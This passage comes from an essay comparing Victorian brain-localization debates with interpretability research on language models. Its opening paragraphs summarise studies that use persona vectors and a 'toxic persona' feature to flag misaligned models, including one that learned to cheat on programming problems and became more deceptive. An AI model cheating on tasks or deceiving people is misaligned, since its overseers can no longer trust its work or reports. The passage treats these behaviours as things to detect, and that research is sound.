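A signal that serves only as a warning has to accompany the trait reliably. The developer does not have to establish that the feature is a goal, or that no other site would work as well. By this standard, the evidence for localized traits is good. Before a model began to write an answer, Chen and colleagues could use the activity along a trait's persona vector to estimate how strongly the answer would show that trait. They also found that changes along the vectors during training closely matched changes in the model's behaviour, and they used the vectors to flag training data likely to cause unwanted changes.

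Wang and colleagues could perfectly separate the harmful models they examined from the harmless ones by how much the toxic persona feature's activity had risen. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the models still scored zero on the researchers' test for misbehaviour. The test detected misbehaviour only when bad examples made up 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code.

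The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the same test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive. The researchers had not chosen the feature to detect cheating, so its activity in this model is better evidence that it tracks something general than its success on the models they used to find it.

The researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but a developer may not. So they repeated the first step using only the training data, without the questions that revealed the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three related features for sarcasm were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. A developer would have to examine those 100 and recognise which were warnings.

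## How the evidence was combined and the argument partly settled

By 1900 most physiologists and physicians accepted that the cortex has specialised parts, although every kind of evidence for this had known faults. Disease damaged too much tissue at once, electric current spread beyond the spot being stimulated, and animals differed from people. Localizers answered that all these kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. Such agreement is strong evidence if the methods' errors are independent. If four such methods each have a 20 percent chance of supporting a false claim, all four will support it only about once in 600 times (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If three of them always give the same result as the first, all four will support it 20 percent of the time, so the other three add no evidence.

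### Four fields that relied on one another

Star, a sociologist, studied how British localizers combined their evidence between 1870 and 1906. She used Ferrier's laboratory notebooks and the patient records of the National Hospital in Queen Square, London, and followed four fields: neurology, surgery, pathology and physiology. People in each field knew the weaknesses of their own work but treated the other fields' results as settled. Surgeons relied on the neurologists' and physiologists' maps to decide where to cut. Pathologists relied on physicians' descriptions of symptoms. Physiologists looked to patients to confirm what they saw in animals, and neurologists looked to anatomy and to discoveries they expected to come later.

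Ferrier's notebooks record doubts that his readers in other fields did not see. In 1873 he noted that an eyelid had been twitching before he applied the current, and on another day he wrote that bleeding made it hard to tell where the electrodes were. When he sent his results to the Royal Society, a referee, George Rolleston, thought Ferrier had misplaced some regions and noticed that the numbers on his diagrams did not match those in an earlier paper. Rolleston suggested correcting the diagrams rather than repeating the experiments.

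When results did not fit, researchers in one field could blame the crudeness of another field's methods. Ferrier wrote in 1876 that only animal experiments could supply precise data, because disease is rarely confined to one area. The physiologist Michael Foster called bedside cases "broken reeds" when taken alone, but he also called the animal results conflicting. The surgeon William Macewen later claimed that some lesions in patients were more delicate experiments than any human being could perform. In Star's view, this made the theory look firmer than any of its parts, and no single field could refute it.

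Standard atlases helped connect the fields because a numbered map of a typical brain suited both surgeons and physiologists. Surgeons had to find the right place quickly and could not study the individual brain first, while physiologists wanted results that applied to more than one monkey. In 1876 Ferrier transferred his numbered regions from animal brains to a drawing of a human one, and Star found almost no objection to this. One exception was the neurologist William Gowers, who remarked in 1888 that nobody had seen symptoms in people matching the centres marked on certain folds. The anatomists who examined Goltz's dog after the 1881 congress had also warned that folds vary so much between dogs that experiments on one are a poor basis for mapping another.

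### How the localizers argued

Star lists the tactics that both sides used. One was to concede a criticism without changing anything in practice. Victor Horsley, a surgeon at Queen Square, agreed that the whole brain is at work even when a physician attends to one point, but he carried on mapping points. Another was to publicise celebrated cases, such as the removal of a brain tumour in 1884 and a spinal tumour in 1887, while unsuccessful operations often stayed in the hospital's files. Localizers also asked for patience. In 1884 Horsley suggested that one centre could take over from another, admitted that nobody had directly tested this, and described the experiment that would test it.

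They held evidence to different standards. An 1878 article in *Brain*, a journal Ferrier and Jackson had helped found, stated that one clear case of a destroyed region with no loss of function must overturn a great deal of supporting evidence. It also told readers to distrust any report that contradicted uniform experience until the report had met every scientific requirement. A reader who followed both rules could demand far more of a contrary case than of a favourable one.

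Opponents behaved in much the same way. When an autopsy did not explain a patient's symptoms, localizers could suppose that the pathologist had missed a lesion, and Brown-Séquard could suppose that a known lesion had acted on some distant part. Star therefore thinks better arguing did not decide the outcome. The localizers had a hospital, a journal, grants and places to train successors, while their opponents were not organised. The campaign against animal experiments also drew physicians and physiologists together, because localization was one of their best examples of what such experiments could achieve.

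### The case that evidence decided it

Young gives more weight to the experiments. Commissions of physiologists in New York, Boston and Italy checked Fritsch and Hitzig's findings in the 1870s and reported in their favour. Ferrier then found 15 areas of the monkey brain where electric current produced movement, compared with the five Fritsch and Hitzig had found in the dog. By 1901 a standard reference work in philosophy and psychology described the theory of localization, in its broadest form, as "thoroughly substantiated".

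Surgery could show whether the maps of the motor cortex were wrong. In 1884 the physician Alexander Hughes Bennett examined a young farmer with seizures and growing weakness on the left side of his body. Bennett used the maps to predict a tumour near the arm area of the right hemisphere. The surgeon Rickman Godlee opened the skull there and found it just beneath the surface. This confirmed the prediction regardless of any hospital's reputation, though the patient died of an infection about four weeks later.

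How much such successes prove depends on how many operations failed. If a surgeon who chose the site at random would find the tumour once in 15 operations, ten successes in 20 would be strong evidence for the maps, but ten in 150 would be no better than chance. Failures often went unpublished, so the success rate cannot be calculated from the journals. Star adds that surgeons sometimes defined success as finding the tumour and sometimes as curing the patient.

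Evidence also changed Ferrier's mind on some points, and in *The Croonian Lectures on Cerebral Localisation* (1890) he accepted that recent work required important changes to accepted doctrine. That work included a report that two pigeons could still avoid obstacles and land on a perch, although an independent examiner had confirmed that their cerebral hemispheres were gone. Ferrier explained such cases by comparing species. A bony fish without its hemispheres can tell a worm from a piece of string, but a dogfish without them cannot find the food around it. The bony fish hunts by sight, which depends on parts of the brain that the operation spares, and the dogfish hunts by smell, which depends on the hemispheres. This explanation can be tested on other species. Ferrier also rejected the idea that one part of the cortex substitutes for another, and agreed with his opponents that such substitution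 would undermine localization.

Organization alone is therefore a poor explanation of why localization won. Phrenologists also had societies and journals, and Brown-Séquard held one of the most prestigious chairs in France, yet they lost. But Star's account explains well why localizers kept details that the evidence did not support. By 1906 Sherrington had shown that the motor cortex responds less consistently than a map of fixed points implies, yet he dedicated his book to Ferrier, and physiologists went on drawing such maps. In 1947 the neurologist Francis Walshe complained that they were fitting Sherrington's results into the theory those results had damaged most. The broad claim that movement depends on a particular strip of cortex has survived every later method, unlike the mosaic of fixed points, which owed more to the atlases.

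### The return to holism

The First World War left thousands of young men with head wounds, and some of the physicians who examined them lost confidence in the maps of language in the brain. The English neurologist Henry Head mocked the "diagram makers" of the previous generation and, in a 1926 book that Star quotes, wrote of their "serene dogmatism". He thought aphasia disturbed the use of symbols in general rather than removing separate stores of words. But he still described four kinds of aphasia and linked them to damage in different parts of the brain.

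In Germany, Kurt Goldstein argued that brain damage changes how the whole person deals with the world. He described patients who could drink from a full glass but could not show how to drink from an empty one. He thought they had lost the "abstract attitude", the ability to think beyond the immediate situation. Such a loss would explain why Goldstein saw problems in many tasks at once, but so could a large wound that damaged several specialised regions. Flourens's argument from his pigeon experiments had the same flaw. Goldstein still accepted many of the older findings about where damage causes particular language disorders.

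### Geschwind and the cut connection

In 1965 the American neurologist Norman Geschwind published a long paper in *Brain* that revived another explanation, argued decades earlier by Wernicke and Dejerine, that some disorders result from cutting the connections between regions that still work. In 1892 Dejerine had described a man who could write but could not read what he had written. A stroke had destroyed the man's left visual cortex, so he saw words only with the right hemisphere. It had also damaged the back of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres, so what he saw could not reach the language regions on the left. He could still write because those regions were intact.

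Geschwind and the psychologist Edith Kaplan had found a similar separation in a patient with damage to the corpus callosum. He could follow a spoken instruction with his right hand but often not with his left. He could not name an object held out of sight in his left hand, though he could use it or pick it out again by touch. When a patient cannot mime an action on request, comparing the two hands is therefore a way to choose between Goldstein's explanation and Geschwind's. The general loss of abstract thought that Goldstein proposed should affect both hands, while the cut Geschwind proposed, between language regions on the left side of the brain and movement regions on the right, should affect only the left hand.

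Not every patient with such a difficulty has a cut connection, and some of Geschwind's proposals have held up less well. He attributed one disorder, in which people speak and understand fairly well but cannot repeat a sentence, to damage in the fibres between Wernicke's and Broca's areas. Later studies have linked it instead to damage in the cortex near the back end of that pathway. But Geschwind had shown that a localizer need not place a whole ability in one region, because an ability can fail when a region loses its input as well as when the region itself is damaged.

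### What neuroscientists now agree on

Most neuroscientists now hold that regions are specialised and that complex abilities depend on networks of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that illustrates how both can be true. Nuo Li and colleagues studied a region at the front of the motor cortex, present in both hemispheres, whose activity predicts a mouse's next movement. When they briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. Each side can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other.

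Neuroscientists still disagree about how specialised many regions are, and whether a region is better described by a task, such as recognising faces, or by an operation that several tasks share. They also disagree about how much the widespread activity in brain scans and cell recordings contributes to behaviour. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, researchers could tell a picture's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the picture. The dispute over lesion network mapping shows that a network can be as hard to establish as a single centre.

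### Borrowed certainty in interpretability

Interpretability researchers can borrow certainty in the way Star describes. They use a probe to choose where to steer, and successful steering then seems to confirm the probe. They use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, and a successful edit seems to confirm the trace. In both cases, researchers discovered the problem only when they ran tests in which the results of the two methods could have conflicted. Wang and Veitch steered random heads, and Hase's team edited layers that tracing had not picked.

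Few studies directly compare two senses of localization, and most of those compare causal with editable localization. There is less evidence on whether models use information where it is easiest to read, and almost none on whether that is also the best place to edit it. In one of the few comparisons of reading and use, Sharma and Le found that a model represented demographic information strongly in its early layers, but that this information affected the model's answers mostly through later ones. Nobody seems to have carefully measured all three senses for the same facts in the same model.

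Even a single method can give conflicting results, depending on the choices an analyst makes. European law may require companies to provide evidence of how their systems reach decisions, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether a circuit could serve as that evidence. The test case was GPT-2 Small completing the sentence about Mary and John. Mahale registered the plan in advance and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to score a circuit, using only settings from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim about the circuit. Of the pairs of claims Mahale compared, 73.2 percent disagreed.

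That figure overstates the problem if analysts disagree only about the circuit's size. When Mahale held the size fixed and left it out of the claim, 27.1 percent of the pairs still disagreed. This result comes from one small model and one task, but researchers have studied that task the most, so disagreement may well be worse on less familiar ones.

### A shared benchmark

A benchmark can reduce such disagreement by making everyone take the same test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the models, the tasks and the replacement texts, and kept some test questions private. Part of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Let *m* measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* is

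*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where ∅ is the model with every part replaced. If the intact model scores 4, the fully replaced model 0 and the circuit 3, then *f* is 0.75. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1 percent of the model's connections. One score averages *f* over these sizes and rewards circuits that do the task well. Another averages the distance between *f* and 1, so it penalises a circuit that beats the whole model by leaving out parts that oppose the answer.

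*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition. On the sentences about Mary and John, random circuits in GPT-2 Small had an average distance of 0.75, while circuits found by the best methods had 0.02. So these methods find something that random choice does not. But success in one model does not guarantee success in another. One method that scored 0.02 in GPT-2 scored 0.57 on the same task in a different model, where random circuits scored 0.72.

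Some of the best entries averaged the results of several methods. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between methods but not errors they share, and most of these methods were variants of one technique. Another entry came closer to a real check by discarding connections that seemed to help with some examples and hurt with others.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so they could test whether a method ranked the true connections above the false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. One method scored 0.78 on this test but had a poor distance of 0.29 in GPT-2, while another scored 0.71 and had an excellent distance of 0.03 in GPT-2. These results come from two different models, and the GPT-2 test replaced activity in the same way as the second method, which gave that method an advantage. Still, a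 circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour well may not be the one the model uses.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as which country a city is in, in a model's activity. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method that uses labelled examples to search for the variable did best. All these tests measure the effects of changing activity, so they compare methods for causal localization but not for the other two senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether probes, autoencoders and methods that search with labelled examples arrive at equivalent features, which is easier to answer than whether any of them has found the true features. Agreement is informative only if the methods do not share their assumptions, since Victorian localizers would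 also have passed a test of agreement.

### Borrowing from network neuroscience

*A Path Already Walked* (2026) proposes that interpretability researchers adopt the statistics neuroscientists use to describe brain networks. It requires researchers to state beforehand what counts as a part, how an effect becomes a connection, which prompts define the network, which null model to use and what behaviour the result should predict. It also distinguishes three kinds of connection that are easy to confuse: weights between parts, correlations between their activity, and the effects that changing one part has on another.

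One of its eight proposed tests concerns a "rich club", a group of highly connected parts that are also unusually well connected to one another. The statistic is

Φ(*k*) / Φ_random(*k*)

where Φ(*k*) is the share of possible links that exist among parts with more than *k* connections, and Φ_random(*k*) is the average share in randomised networks. Imagine ten busy attention heads with 30 links among them. If each head keeps its number of links but the links are otherwise random, there might still be 28. The ratio is then only 1.07, and most of the apparent club follows from the heads having many links to begin with. The random networks must also respect the order of the layers, because information in these models flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

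The proposal reports no experiments on language models, so it is not yet evidence that they have such networks. Its most useful feature is that it specifies what result would count as failure for each test. For example, the rich-club test fails if the ratio is 1 or lower, or if the club's members are no more important to the model's behaviour than expected by chance.

### How models differ from brains

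A researcher with a model's weights can record every part of the model at once. They can also repeat a run with only tiny rounding differences, so any larger change must come from the intervention. Experiments on animals can't be repeated this closely because an animal is never in quite the same state twice. Both advantages require the weights, which companies usually keep private for their strongest models.

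Even with complete access to a model, researchers cannot test every combination of its parts. The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, but there are 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) ways to choose which to remove. Researchers still have to guess which combinations matter, and a wrong guess can mislead them as it misled Lashley.

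Neuroscientists also have no equivalent of the random-weight copies that serve as null models, and they cannot retrain a brain from scratch. Interpretability researchers can train a small model many times from different starting values, or leave a topic out of its training data, and see what changes. This is usually too expensive with the largest models.

Retrained models also lack the consistent layout that makes brains easier to compare. Development puts the motor cortex in much the same place in nearly everyone, so an atlas made from some people is useful for others. In a model, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the sum *W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*h*) exactly the same. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs to put a function in the same numbered neuron.

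Larger patterns may recur even when individual features and heads do not. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different features that together span much the same directions. They also cite studies in which the steps a model used for a task stayed similar as training went on, although the heads that carried them out changed. A description of the steps can therefore remain correct after further training has made a list of the heads wrong.
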